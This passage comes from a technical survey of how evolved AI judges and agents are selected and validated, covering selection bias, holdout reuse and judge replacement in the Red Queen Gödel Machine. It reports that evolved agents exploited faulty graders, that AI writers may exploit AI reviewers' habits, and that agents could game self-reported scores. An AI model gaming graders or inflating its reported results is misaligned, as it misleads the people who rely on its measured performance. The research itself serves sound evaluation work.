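|---|---|---|
| 100 test solutions | 0.670 | 0.700 |
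| Full benchmark | 0.561 | 0.601 |
| Full benchmark without the test solutions | 0.549 | 0.590 |

The last row follows by subtraction from the other two. The evolved grader's accuracy falls by ten points between the test sample and the full benchmark, probably because the test sample is easier rather than because of overfitting. ProofAutoGrader's accuracy falls by eleven points, even though the search had not fitted or selected it on any of these solutions.

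Only about 1% of random samples of 100 solutions would be this much easier for ProofAutoGrader. The mix of grades in the test sample may explain why it was easier. On the full benchmark, ProofAutoGrader recognises 92% of fully correct solutions, but only about 8% of those that experts classed as "almost" correct. Judging by the reported gains, these "almost" correct solutions make up about 16% of the benchmark. The evolved grader's instructions put the expected share at only about 6%. If the meta agent took that figure from the solutions it had seen, and the test sample had a similar mix, ProofAutoGrader would be expected to score about 0.64 on that sample. However, the meta agent may have guessed the figure.

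The evolved grader kept its advantage on the full benchmark, where its four-point lead is much stronger evidence than a three-point lead on 100 solutions. However, the full benchmark includes the 200 training and validation solutions. If the grader had overfitted to those, they would account for part of its lead.

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from intermediate grades. The evolved grader correctly identified 43 "almost" solutions, compared with 13 for ProofAutoGrader, and 72 "partial" ones, compared with 47. The share of fully correct solutions it recognised was six percentage points lower. Its average error hardly changed, falling from 17.8% to 17.5% of the scale. Giving 7 points to a solution worth 6 counts as a complete failure in the accuracy score but barely affects the average error. The search chose parents by accuracy, and choosing them by average error might have produced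 a different grader.

Most searches that did not start from ProofAutoGrader failed to beat its test accuracy of 0.670. Five runs from the basic initial program had a median of 0.610 and a best of 0.680. Five that started from programs evolved on the other tasks had a median of 0.640 and a best of 0.720. The 0.700 comes from a single grader, with no interval to show how much the result would vary between runs.

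### The missing comparison

The validation split plausibly helped, but none of these results shows by how much. Zhang and colleagues ran versions without the archive, without an evolving meta agent, and with different rules for choosing parents, but they report none without the validation split.

The closest evidence comes from a comparison of three ways to choose parents. The average of the paper review and robotics test scores was 0.428 when the search chose parents at random and 0.532 when it used the usual rule. The average was 0.491 when the search started with random selection but the meta agent could rewrite the selection rule. In every run of this third version, the meta agent invented a rule that gave a bonus to programs with few children. None of the differences was statistically significant.

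If choosing parents by score instead of at random made too little difference to detect in five runs, the effect of using validation scores instead of training scores would probably be even harder to detect. The validation split may matter more for the final choice, when the developer picks a judge based on a single score.

A proper experiment would separate the use of validation scores to choose parents from their use to pick the final judge. One group of searches would choose parents by training scores and another by validation scores. The researchers would then pick one judge by each score from every finished archive and test both. Picking and testing the judges would take little compute, because Zhang and colleagues have released their logs and agents. They estimate that running a judge on 100 papers takes about 0.5 million tokens, compared with about 84 million for a whole search.

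The extension by Xie and colleagues adds a useful feature that can weaken the separation between editing and selection. Before testing a child, their system uses a language model to predict the outcome on each item. If the predicted score, corrected for past errors, is lower than the parent's actual score, the meta agent sees the predictions and may revise its edit. For paper review and proof grading, this score is validation accuracy, so the predictions appear to cover individual validation items, which the meta agent is not supposed to learn about.

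For paper review, this system's best validation accuracy so far, averaged over the search, was 5.9% higher than that of *Hyperagents*. Xie and colleagues had no test papers, so some of this gain could come from overfitting to the validation papers. For proof grading, they had 100 test solutions, on which a version whose predictor had already evolved on other tasks beat *Hyperagents* by eight percentage points in median accuracy.

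### Choosing parents item by item

An average score can hide a judge that is good at something the others cannot do. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems for evolving AI agents, including GEPA, which selects parents using their scores on individual validation items. GEPA finds the candidates with the best score on each item and drops those that add nothing to the others. It then picks a parent at random, with each remaining candidate's probability proportional to the number of items on which it is among the best. This is a form of Pareto selection, which keeps candidates with different strengths instead of ranking them all on one scale.

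The next table applies both rules to three childless judges and five papers:

| Judge | Papers it gets right | Chance under the *Hyperagents* rule | Chance under GEPA's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 57% | 80% |
| E | 1, 2, 3 | 41% | 0% |
| F | 5 | 2% | 20% |

GEPA's rule never selects E, because D gets the same papers right and one more. F has a real chance of being selected despite its low accuracy, because only F is right about paper 5. If F has learned something that D lacks, a child of F might keep it and be a better judge.

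This reasoning is weaker for accept-or-reject verdicts than for programming. Writing the only program that passes a hard test is good evidence of skill, but a judge can be the only one to get a paper right by luck. A judge that accepts everything is right about every paper that should be accepted, including those that all the other judges wrongly reject, so GEPA's rule would probably keep it.

Suppose such a judge joined A, B and C, and half of the papers were accepted. It would be among the best on 50 papers, compared with 66 for B, so GEPA's rule would draw it about three quarters as often as B. The *Hyperagents* rule would draw it a little over a third as often as B. Wang and colleagues tested GEPA on banking customer-service tasks and computer-terminal tasks, so their results do not show how well it works for evolving judges.

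### Scoring a parent by its descendants

A parent is useful to a search if it leads to better programs, even if it isn't very good itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, therefore uses the results of an agent's descendants when deciding which agent to modify. Zhang and colleagues used a score of this kind for a different purpose, to choose which programs to transfer from paper review and robotics to proof grading. For a program $i$ with a set of descendants $D(i)$, the growth score is

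$$G(i) = \frac{1}{|D(i)|}\sum_{j \in D(i)} (\alpha_j - \alpha_i)\,0.6^{\,d(i,j)},$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the number of generations between $i$ and its descendant $j$. A child's improvement counts for 60% of its size and a grandchild's for 36%, because later edits may deserve more of the credit for distant improvements.

Suppose judge A, with a validation accuracy of 0.60, has two children scoring 0.66 and 0.64 and a grandchild scoring 0.70. Its growth score is

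$$\frac{0.06 \times 0.6 + 0.04 \times 0.6 + 0.10 \times 0.36}{3} = 0.032.$$

If judge B has an accuracy of 0.66, two children scoring 0.67 and 0.62, and a grandchild scoring 0.68, its growth score is −0.004. A has therefore been a better starting point than B, even though B is the better judge.

A growth score can't be used to evaluate a new program, which has no descendants yet, and Zhang and colleagues considered only programs with at least three descendants. Growth scores can also mislead when validation scores are noisy. If a judge's validation score is too low by chance, its descendants will seem to improve on it even if they are no better.

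Zhang and colleagues fixed the meta agents of the programs chosen in this way and let them edit graders for 50 iterations. The best graders reached a median test accuracy of 0.630, while the initial meta agent's graders stayed at 0.0. Transferring only the meta agents gave 0.620, so the gain came more from better editing than from any skill at judging. The experiment doesn't show that growth scores are a better way to choose programs than validation scores, because the researchers did not try transferring the programs with the highest validation scores.

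### Whether the best program makes the best parent

Wang and colleagues tested whether high-scoring agents make good parents. They formed four pools of agents, one for each combination of two task sets (banking and terminal) and two agent frameworks. Each pool held the final agents from four evolution methods, including *Hyperagents* and GEPA. The same editing procedure made three children from each agent, and every parent and child attempted the test tasks eight times. The best parent was the agent whose children improved on it most, on average.

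In none of the four pools did the parent with the highest test score yield the largest mean improvement. Wang and colleagues also calculated how often three existing selection rules would have picked the best parent. The rules had access only to training or validation results:

| Tasks | Agent framework | Average chance of picking the best parent | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | MiniSWE | 17.5% | 25% |
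| Banking | Codex | 8.8% | 25% |
| Terminal | MiniSWE | 59.5% | 25% |
| Terminal | Codex | 55.7% | 25% |

One of the three rules always picks the agent with the highest validation score, so in each pool it contributes either 0 or 33 points to the average. It must have picked the wrong parent in both banking pools, and it probably picked the best one in both terminal pools. If so, the agent with the highest validation score in each terminal pool did not have the highest test score. This would not be surprising, because the validation score came from a single attempt at 19 tasks.

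The finding is weaker evidence against choosing high scorers than it appears. If test scores had nothing to do with improvement, the top scorer would still fail to be the best parent in all four pools 32% of the time. A high scorer also has less room to improve, and part of its score may be luck that its children do not share. With 160 attempts at the terminal tasks, chance could shift a score by up to four points, which is at least as large as the best parents' average improvements there (4.0 and 1.5 points). In one banking pool, the best parent's children scored two points lower than it did on average, so every parent in that pool had produced worse children on average.

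The parent with the largest gain may not be the best choice for a search either. A parent that scores 70% and gains two points produces a better child than one that scores 60% and gains eight. The weaker parent is the better choice only if its descendants keep improving, which this experiment could not test because it covered a single generation. The experiment also involved no AI judges, and the *Hyperagents* runs that supplied some of the parents had selected on training scores.

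In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested which agents a search should keep as possible parents. They replayed 16 searches under the original rules and under a stricter rule, which required a new agent to beat the current one on average without doing much worse on the tasks the current one could already solve. The original rules kept the best agent in 15 searches, and the stricter rule kept it in six. Keeping more agents makes it easier to include the best one, and after adjusting for this, the stricter rule did better with one framework and worse with the other. A stricter rule leaves the search fewer weak parents to waste edits on, but it risks discarding the best agent.

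The improved method that Wang and colleagues designed from these results still picks the agent with the highest validation score as the parent. When several agents tie, it prefers the one that does worse than the original agent on the fewest validation tasks. In all four settings, the new method was more reliable than the one it modified. But it also changed how the system diagnosed failures, made edits and kept new agents, so the results don't show how much the tie-breaking rule contributed.

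## Why choosing by validation score uses up the validation set

A validation score is a fair estimate of a judge's accuracy only if the score was not used to choose the judge. An evolutionary search uses validation scores many times, first to choose parents and then to pick the final judge. Each choice favours judges that scored well on those papers by chance, so the final judge's score is usually too high, even if the editing program never had access to the validation papers.

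### The size of selection bias

Suppose 100 judges all have a true accuracy of 60% and make independent errors on 100 validation papers. Each score has a standard error of 4.9 points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring judge will score about $60 + 2.5 \times 4.9 = 72\%$. The extra 12 points are selection bias, the upward error from choosing a judge for its high score. On new papers, this judge will be right 60% of the time.

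In general, if $k$ judges have the same true accuracy $p$, the best score on $n$ items will be about

$$p + c_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws (1.54 for 10 judges, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000). With a true accuracy of 60%, this gives:

| Judges compared | Best score on 100 papers | Best score on 400 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 64% |
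| 100 | 72% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 68% |

Four times as many papers halve the bias. Ten times as many judges add only about four points to it on 100 papers.

Selection can still be worthwhile when the judges differ in true accuracy. If their true accuracies average 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer of 100 judges will score about 74% on 100 papers and have a true accuracy of about 64%. It is four points more accurate than the average judge, although its score overstates its accuracy by ten points. With 400 papers, the top scorer will score about 70% and have a true accuracy of about 66%.

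The judges in a search make correlated errors because they all read the same papers and a child judge keeps most of its parent's code. Luck can create a gap between two judges' scores only on papers where their verdicts differ. If any two equally accurate judges differ on $d$ of 100 papers, the bias in the best of 100 scores is about $2.5\sqrt{d/2}$ points. Independent judges with 60% accuracy would differ on 48 papers, which gives the 12 points above. The bias falls to about 8 points if judges differ on 20 papers, and to about 3.5 if they differ on four.

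Drawing parents by weighted lottery also reduces the bias. If the *Hyperagents* selection rule drew from the 100 equal and independent judges, and none had children yet, the average parent's score would be about 1.7 points too high instead of 12. But the lottery also does less to favor judges that are really better. With true accuracies that vary by 3 points, the average parent would be only about 0.6 points better than the average judge, compared with 4 points for the top scorer. The lottery doesn't reduce the bias in the final judge's score, because the search picks that judge by highest score.

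### How luck passes between generations

These calculations assume that the list of judges was fixed before any of them were scored. In an evolutionary search, the scores of earlier judges determine which judges are created later. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of the data. Suppose a judge becomes a parent because it was right by luck about three borderline validation papers. Its child keeps most of its rules and will probably be right about the same three. If the next edit happens to correct two more, the grandchild has five lucky verdicts. The editing program has seen none of these papers, but choosing parents by validation score has put information about the papers' labels into the code.

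Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain why the usual statistical corrections fail here. When the list of tests is fixed in advance, an analyst can correct for the number of tests. When each test depends on earlier answers, the analyst must also correct for every list that different answers would have produced. Answers containing $k$ bits of information allow up to $2^k$ lists, so the probability that a guarantee fails can rise by a factor of up to $2^k$. Choosing one parent from an archive of $N$ judges reveals up to $\log_2 N$ bits. Over 100 choices from an archive that grows by one judge each time, the total could reach 525 bits, while the accept-or-reject decisions on 100 papers contain only 100 bits. Choosing by lottery reveals much less than this maximum, but the general guarantee no longer applies.

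A simulation by Dwork and colleagues shows how much adaptive reuse can inflate a holdout score. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no program could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then predicted labels by a vote of the 500 with the strongest correlations. These predictions were over 63% accurate on the holdout set.

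The best single attribute would have scored only about 52%. Most of the error came from adding up hundreds of small coincidences. A search can build up error in the same way by keeping one lucky edit after another.

### Overfitting the selection score

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied this problem with small statistical classifiers. They created 1,000 datasets of 64 points from an artificial problem whose true answer they knew. For each dataset, they adjusted the classifier's settings step by step to lower its cross-validation error, which is measured by repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. On average, the cross-validation error kept falling, but the error on new data fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as further adjustments fitted the classifier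 to chance patterns in the sample.

The same problem occurs in real data. A simple classifier used one setting to measure how similar two cases were, and a flexible one used a separate setting for each feature. The flexible classifier could copy the simple one by making all its settings equal, so its best possible accuracy was at least as high. Yet on eight of 13 datasets it had a better selection score and a higher test error than the simple one. On the "heart" dataset, the error measure used for selection fell from 42.6 with the simple classifier to 37.0 with the flexible one, while the test error rose from 16.7% to 22.8%. An evolving judge can change in even more ways, since the editor can rewrite the whole program, but a search tests far fewer versions than a numerical optimiser can.

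With 64 validation points, the chosen classifier could be badly underfitted or overfitted, depending on the sample. With 256, the chosen settings clustered much more closely around the best ones. Cawley and Talbot conclude that low variance in a selection score matters at least as much as lack of bias, because an equal error in every score doesn't change the ranking.

### A holdout set built for reuse

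Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure called Thresholdout that allows an analyst to reuse a holdout set safely. It hides the holdout score unless the score reveals overfitting. For a judge, it would work like this:

1. The developer may use the training papers freely, but only a gatekeeper program can read the holdout papers. The developer gives the program a threshold, such as four points, and a budget.
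2. The developer submits a judge, and the program calculates its accuracy on both sets.
3. If the two accuracies differ by less than the threshold, to which the program adds random noise, it returns the training accuracy. The developer learns only that the judge has not noticeably overfitted.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added. It also deducts one from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
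5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting to the holdout set. In theory, it can check a number of judges that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided few of them overfit. But *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad candidates Thresholdout can handle grows only with the square of that size.

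A hundred papers are far too few for this method. With 100 papers in each split, the training and validation accuracies of a judge that has not overfitted will differ by more than four points in over half of cases, and these chance differences would quickly use up the budget. The formal guarantee requires about 1.4 million labelled papers for 100 judges, answers within 10 points, 95% confidence and the smallest possible budget. Dwork and colleagues did not intend anyone to use the proof's settings directly, and their own simulation used looser ones.

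### Evidence that reuse often does little harm

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, offers a natural test of whether reusing a validation set causes overfitting. Contestants submit many models and see their scores on a public leaderboard, but a separate test set, used only once, decides the final ranking. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited these competitions as clear evidence that reuse leads to overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, 2019) later compared the public and final rankings systematically across 120 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

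The same has happened with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that thousands of papers have used to compare image classifiers. When Recht and colleagues (2019) tested existing classifiers on new photographs, the classifiers ranked in nearly the same order as before, according to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025). This means that people had mostly chosen the right models, though the scores may still have been inflated. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automatic searches for a model's best settings, which resemble an evolutionary search more closely than the ImageNet comparisons do. About 60% of the runs showed no overfitting to the validation score.

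Several features of these settings probably limited the harm. Competing image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, so chance alone is unlikely to separate their scores by much. ImageNet's validation set has tens of thousands of photographs, so the standard error of a score is a fraction of a percentage point. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* also cites theoretical work showing that overfitting through reuse is harder when there are many possible labels. The reassuring results may not apply to a paper judge, which has only 100 validation papers and chooses between two verdicts rather than ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

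### Luck that disappears when a test is repeated

A program's score can be high by luck in two ways. The items may happen to suit the program, an advantage that will recur whenever it is tested on them. Because a language model may answer the same question differently each time, the program may also have had a good run, which it will not repeat even on the same items. Researchers can separate the two by testing the program again on the same items and then on new ones.

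Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, repeated such tests on a large scale, with 1,030 evolution runs using seven methods and six models. They tested the resulting agents more than 2.1 million times. The methods evolved prompts, written guidance, memories or the code around a fixed language model. Zeng and colleagues argue that these searches often stall because the scores are too noisy to distinguish the good candidates, even when the search has produced some.

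Zeng and colleagues recovered the versions from runs of two methods on computer-terminal tasks, with eight runs for each combination of method and model. During the search, each version had attempted each of the 18 validation tasks once. Measured by these scores, the agents had improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When they had every version attempt the same tasks eight times, the change from the starting version was between +0.4 and −3.2 points.

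An agent that had memorised how to solve those tasks would have kept its advantage, because the tasks were the same. The recorded gains must therefore have come mostly from lucky runs. Judging by Zeng and colleagues' other measurements, a score from one attempt at each of 18 tasks has a standard error of about six points, so a search that keeps the highest scores can easily record a gain of that size by luck.

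In another experiment, they created 100 pieces of written guidance, called skills, and tested whether various selectors could tell good ones from bad. For each task, most selectors had a single attempt per skill to go on. The researchers measured the skills' real quality using the remaining attempts:

| Basis for the choice | Picked the better of two skills |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% |
| Result of one attempt | 49.7% |
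| GEPA's parent-selection rule, two attempts | 48.6% |
| AI judge scoring one attempt with each skill | 45.4% |
| AI judge comparing one attempt with each skill | 49.0% |

None did reliably better than chance, partly because they had so little information. A single attempt either passes or fails, so many pairs of skills tie, and the experiment broke ties at random. A search that adds up results over 18 tasks has more information, but still not enough in the re-evaluated runs.

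Zeng and colleagues also checked that there were good skills to find. They took a separate pool of 100 skills and gave the agent 16 attempts at each of ten tasks with each skill. When they chose the best skill for each task, the estimated success rate rose from 49.2% with one skill to choose from to 61.8% with all 100. They then simulated 100 equally good skills, and the same estimate still rose to 58.4%. Selection bias therefore accounts for almost three quarters of the apparent improvement, and the remaining 3.4 points reflect real differences between skills.

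Some other benchmarks showed gains of 10 to 40 points, which are too large to be luck. Zeng and colleagues traced most of these gains to faults in the graders, which makes them a form of over-optimisation. For example, one spreadsheet grader read formulas without calculating them, so it treated every formula as an empty cell. Evolution raised the score of GPT-5.4 nano from 33.5% to 64.6%, but one instruction to write numbers instead of formulas raised it to 62.5% alone. Repairing the graders across the affected benchmarks cut the median gain from 17.6 points to 0.8. A few gains remained, including 5.5 to 7.6 points on a question-answering benchmark where the agents had learned to find more of the relevant articles. Held-out tasks could not reveal the faults because the same graders scored them.

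In 16 searches with one of the methods, Zeng and colleagues averaged 16 validation attempts per task instead of relying on one. The final agents' mean test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best agent's rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single attempts, a mediocre agent could get a lucky validation score of about 80%, and later agents could not beat it, so the search stalled within four rounds. Averaging removed these misleadingly high scores but required 16 times as many validation attempts.

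The evidence on selecting candidates comes only from terminal tasks, which a program checks by running tests. Most of the study's other tasks also have checkable results or answers, so applying the findings to judges fitted to human verdicts is an inference. Many AI judges repeat nearly all their verdicts when asked again, so a judge's score should depend less on luck in a single run. It should depend more on which papers are in the validation set and which committees happened to decide them, and repeated runs cannot correct for either.

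### Ranking candidates without the validation labels

An AI judge can compare candidates without using any validation labels. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) describes SIFT, a system that does this for coding agents that edit their own code. The judge reads the source code of each new agent and compares it with up to ten strong agents from the archive, without access to the benchmark tasks or results. SIFT uses the Bradley–Terry model to rank the agents from their wins and losses, then favours parents that have both a high rank and high benchmark accuracy. Each comparison costs about 4 cents, while running a new agent on 50 coding tasks costs about 6 dollars.

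Fu and colleagues tried SIFT on terminal tasks, running one search with the judge and one without. They then tested the leading agents three times on the full benchmark:

| Agent | Score during search (50 tasks) | Average of three full tests (89 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 28% | 29.2% |
| The judge's favourite | 36% | 36.7% |
| Most accurate in the same search | 38% | 28.1% |
| Most accurate in the search without a judge | 38% | 29.2% |

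The two agents with the highest search scores did no better than the starting agent on the full set of 89 tasks, which includes the 50 used in the search. A real ten-point gain on those 50 would have added at least 5.6 points to the full score. Like the gains that Zeng and colleagues re-tested, the gains in the search were probably due mostly to lucky runs. The agent the judge preferred kept its lead. When the judge compared it with the most accurate agent, it found that the most accurate agent's main new feature was switched off by default.

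This seems to conflict with the near-chance results for AI judges in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, but the tasks were different. The judges there read the record of a single attempt, so luck in that attempt could affect their judgments. They also compared short pieces of guidance whose real effects were often small. The judge in SIFT read whole programs and was not influenced by how any run had gone. It was probably also a stronger judge, since Fu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 at a high effort setting, while Zeng and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

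The judge's strength mattered most among the top-ranked agents. Rankings from GPT-5.4 and the weaker GPT-5 both correlated at about 0.7 with full-benchmark scores, each across 20 agents. Among its own top five, GPT-5.4 put every pair in the right order, while GPT-5 got only half of them right. The experiment ran only one terminal search per condition, so it doesn't show how reliably a judge improves the outcome. Fu and colleagues repeated the search with the judge three more times on coding tasks. The resulting agents scored between 32.0% and 35.6%, compared with 29.8% for a single search without a judge.

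A similar system for paper judges could have a language model compare the code of two versions and favour the one whose rules seem more general. This would not use up any information in the validation labels, but the system would rely on the language model's judgement of what makes a good reviewer.

### Whether agents memorise or are just lucky

Toledo and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about noise when they studied agents that enter past Kaggle competitions. They found a large gap between validation and test results. Picking each agent's final entry by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of runs that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. This increase overstates the harm from overfitting because the test score also decides the medals. Picking by test score would win more medals even if the validation scores contained only ordinary sampling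 error.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, investigates what caused the gap. It lists several problems with earlier evaluations: agents reported their own scores and could game them, bugs inflated some results, and candidates tested on different random splits could win by getting an easy split. *AIRA2* instead fixes the splits before the search. Agents train on 80% of the labelled data, the search scores candidates on another 10%, and the last 10% is used only to choose the final entry. A separate program does all the scoring and hides the labels of both smaller sets from the agents.

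With this system, the agents' average percentile on the competition leaderboards rose from 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72, whereas earlier agents had tended to stop improving within a day. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran experiments with parts of the system removed, and concluded that noisy evaluation rather than memorised data had caused the "overfitting" in earlier work.

For these agents, the evidence points more to noise than to memorisation. The balance may differ for a paper judge, because its verdicts are more repeatable and its validation set is small. A developer can find out by testing the winning judge again. Suppose it scored 72% during the search, scores 70% when it reviews the same papers again, and scores 62% on new papers from the same conferences. Then about two points of the original score came from a good run, and about eight came from luck with the papers or fitting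 to them, subject to the new test's sampling error.

### More papers, repeated runs and a final test

These two kinds of luck need different remedies. Suppose a judge with 60% accuracy changes its verdict on 10% of papers when it reviews them again. Even unlimited repeat runs on the same 100 papers would lower the standard error of its score only from 4.9 percentage points to 4.4. Reviewing 200 papers once would lower it to 3.5 and use the same amount of compute as reviewing 100 papers twice. Conference decisions already exist for thousands of papers, so a larger validation set is usually the better choice for a paper judge. For agents with erratic results, repeated runs can help more.

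Developers can also separate the search from the final choice, as *AIRA2* does. They might take the five judges with the best validation scores and compare them on 100 papers that the search never used. If the judges are equally accurate and any two differ on 20 papers, the best of the five scores will be about four points too high, compared with eight for the best of 100 judges. The new papers can correct a bad choice, because a judge that won through luck on the validation papers has no advantage on them.

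The winner's score in that comparison is still slightly too high, so the developer needs the test papers. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping test data in a "vault" until the analysis is over. The test removes selection bias but not sampling error. For a judge that scores 60%, using 1,000 test papers instead of 100 would narrow the margin of error from about ten points either way to about three.

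Running several searches and deploying the best result brings the bias back. If five judges each have a true accuracy of 60% and make independent errors, the highest score among them on 100 test papers will be about six points too high on average. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in their headline result by reporting the median of their five runs. Anyone who wanted to use the most accurate of the five paper judges should first test it on new papers.

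## Keeping a judge tied to human verdicts

When a search starts to exploit its judge, developers can replace the judge during the search or correct its scores afterwards. Either way, they need human labels to measure how far the judge's scores now differ from people's verdicts.

### Replacing the judge during a search

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Iacob and colleagues released in June 2026 and revised in October, replaces its judges as it goes. Each program in its archive contains several parts, such as a paper writer, a paper reviewer and a meta agent that edits the rest. For papers, the cycle works as follows:

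1. The system freezes one reviewer. Until the next checkpoint, this copy grades the papers of every writer, so all the writers face the same standard. The period between two checkpoints is an epoch.
2. Meanwhile, the meta agents edit reviewers as well as writers. The system tests the new reviewers, called challengers, on a ground-truth anchor, which is a fixed set of 100 papers with known conference decisions.
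3. At the checkpoint, the system makes a cautious estimate of each reviewer's accuracy on the anchor. The reviewer with the highest estimate wins, and a tie keeps the current one.
4. If a challenger wins, the system freezes it for the next epoch and erases every score that depended on the displaced reviewer. It keeps the papers themselves, and the new reviewer grades them if the search returns to their writers.

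The cautious estimate is a level that the reviewer's accuracy probably exceeds. If a reviewer has been right $S$ times and wrong $F$ times, the system takes the 5th percentile of a Beta$(1+S, 1+F)$ distribution, which describes the plausible values of its accuracy. A reviewer that got 40 of 50 papers right has an estimate of about 69%. A challenger that got 9 of 10 right has a higher raw accuracy, but its estimate is only 64%, so it would not win. If it got 45 of 50 right, its estimate would be about 80%, and it would win.

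Erasing old scores prevents the search from comparing writers by different standards. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 80% of one writer's papers, and its stricter successor accepts 50% of another's. The first writer would look better even if the new reviewer would accept only 30% of that writer's papers. In a run that kept the old scores, program rankings before and after a judge was replaced had a correlation of at least 0.90, so the new judge had little influence. After erasure, the new judge must grade old work again. The system therefore doubles the number of evaluations between checkpoints, which keeps total re-scoring below twice the search budget.

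### What the anchor guarantees

Iacob and colleagues prove a limit on how much a replacement can cost. Let $Q(e)$ be the score that reviewer $e$ would get on the whole anchor. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of this score, then

$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta.$$

Suppose the old reviewer's score is 80% and $\eta$ is 3 points. Its estimated score is then at least 77%. The winner's estimated score must be at least as high, so its actual score is at least 74%. The loss is therefore at most 6 points, with up to 3 from the error in each estimate.

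The guarantee is weak when reviewers have assessed only a few anchor papers, because the cautious estimates are low by design. If the reviewer with 40 correct out of 50 would score 80% on the whole anchor, its estimate of 69% is 11 points too low, and the formula allows a loss of 22 points. Such losses could add up over several replacements. If every reviewer has assessed the whole anchor, however, the reviewer with the highest score always has the highest estimate, so a replacement can't lower the score.

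Even then, the guarantee covers only the 100 papers in the anchor. The system uses those papers both to choose parents and to replace judges, so the reviewers gradually become fitted to them. Developers could reduce this problem by reserving some labelled papers for replacement decisions, or by adding new ones at each checkpoint.

Iacob and colleagues tested the reviewers on another 100 papers that had been kept out of the search. The most accurate Red Queen reviewer was right on 84% of them. A baseline search, which also evolved reviewers but never replaced the judge of its writers, produced one that was right on 88%. The difference could be luck, but there is no sign that replacing the judge led to more accurate reviewers. In proof grading, however, the Red Queen search found a more accurate grader than the baseline did, at a third of the search cost.

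A better anchor score also doesn't ensure better judgments of the search's own outputs. Iacob and colleagues could check this for programming, where tests show whether a proposed code change works. Seven evolved code reviewers served as judge during one search. The first six accepted between 82% and 100% of the changes that failed the tests, even though the anchor score had risen from about 0.2 to 0.36 by the sixth. Only the seventh, with an anchor score of 0.48, rejected most of the failing changes. On 337 changes that both it and an earlier judge had assessed, it accepted 19% of the failing changes, while the earlier judges accepted 85%. But it also accepted fewer of the passing changes, 47% compared with 89%.

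The anchor limits how much the judge can improve as well as how much it can decline. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues explain in a plain-language account of the system that the anchor ties the judge to whatever the labels can already measure. Anchoring a paper reviewer to past decisions does not train it to detect a fault that past committees ignored, or one that appears only in machine-written papers.

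### Leniency towards machine-written papers

The baseline's best reviewer accepted 45% of the human-written test papers but 64% to 86% of the papers from three evolved writers. Self-preference may explain part of this gap, and the writers may also have learned to exploit habits that AI reviewers share. The anchor couldn't reveal the problem because it contained only human-written papers.

Iacob and colleagues therefore added an adversarial pool. When a challenger displaces a reviewer, the machine-written papers that the old reviewer accepted go into the pool, and later reviewers earn credit for rejecting them. A reviewer's score becomes

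$$\frac{p_+}{2} + \frac{p_-}{4} + \frac{r}{4},$$

where $p_+$ is its accuracy on anchor papers that the conference accepted, $p_-$ is its accuracy on those that the conference rejected, and $r$ is the share of the pool it rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything scores 0.5, as does one that accepts everything, so neither extreme pays off.

A lenient reviewer that judges 90% of the anchor's accepted papers and 80% of its rejected ones correctly, but rejects only 20% of the pool, would score 0.70. A stricter reviewer that gets 75% and 85% right, and rejects 80% of the pool, would score 0.79 and win, although its accuracy on the anchor is five points lower. Something similar happened in the experiment. The reviewer that the search chose after the pool was added accepted 32% of the human-written test papers and about 30% of the Red Queen writers' papers, but its accuracy on the test papers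 was 80%, compared with 84% for the earlier reviewers.

Equal acceptance rates don't show that the reviewer treats both kinds of paper correctly. Every machine-written paper in the pool counts as a mistake by the old reviewer, though nobody checked whether some deserved acceptance. Accepting both kinds at the same rate would still be lenient toward the machine-written papers if they were much worse than the human-written ones, and too harsh if they were better.

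The writers also improved, according to a panel of four AI reviewers. Each writer produced 100 papers, and the table gives the share that each reviewer accepted:

| Reviewer | Baseline writer | Best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist's reviewer prompt | 1% | 5% |
| Published *Hyperagents* reviewer | 12% | 40% |
| Baseline's evolved reviewer | 64% | 86% |
| Red Queen reviewer, after the pool | 10% | 31% |
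| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

The best Red Queen writer used about five times as many search tokens as the baseline writer, but another Red Queen writer reached 38.8% with nearly the same number as the baseline. The gain also holds without the Red Queen's own reviewer, with the average rising from about 26% to about 44%.

However, no person read the papers. All four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, which also wrote the papers. The reviewers differed only in their instructions and code, so they may have shared many preferences. The writers worked from the titles and abstracts of existing papers, so the detailed results they reported probably did not come from real experiments. Experts who checked those results might have rejected papers that the panel accepted.

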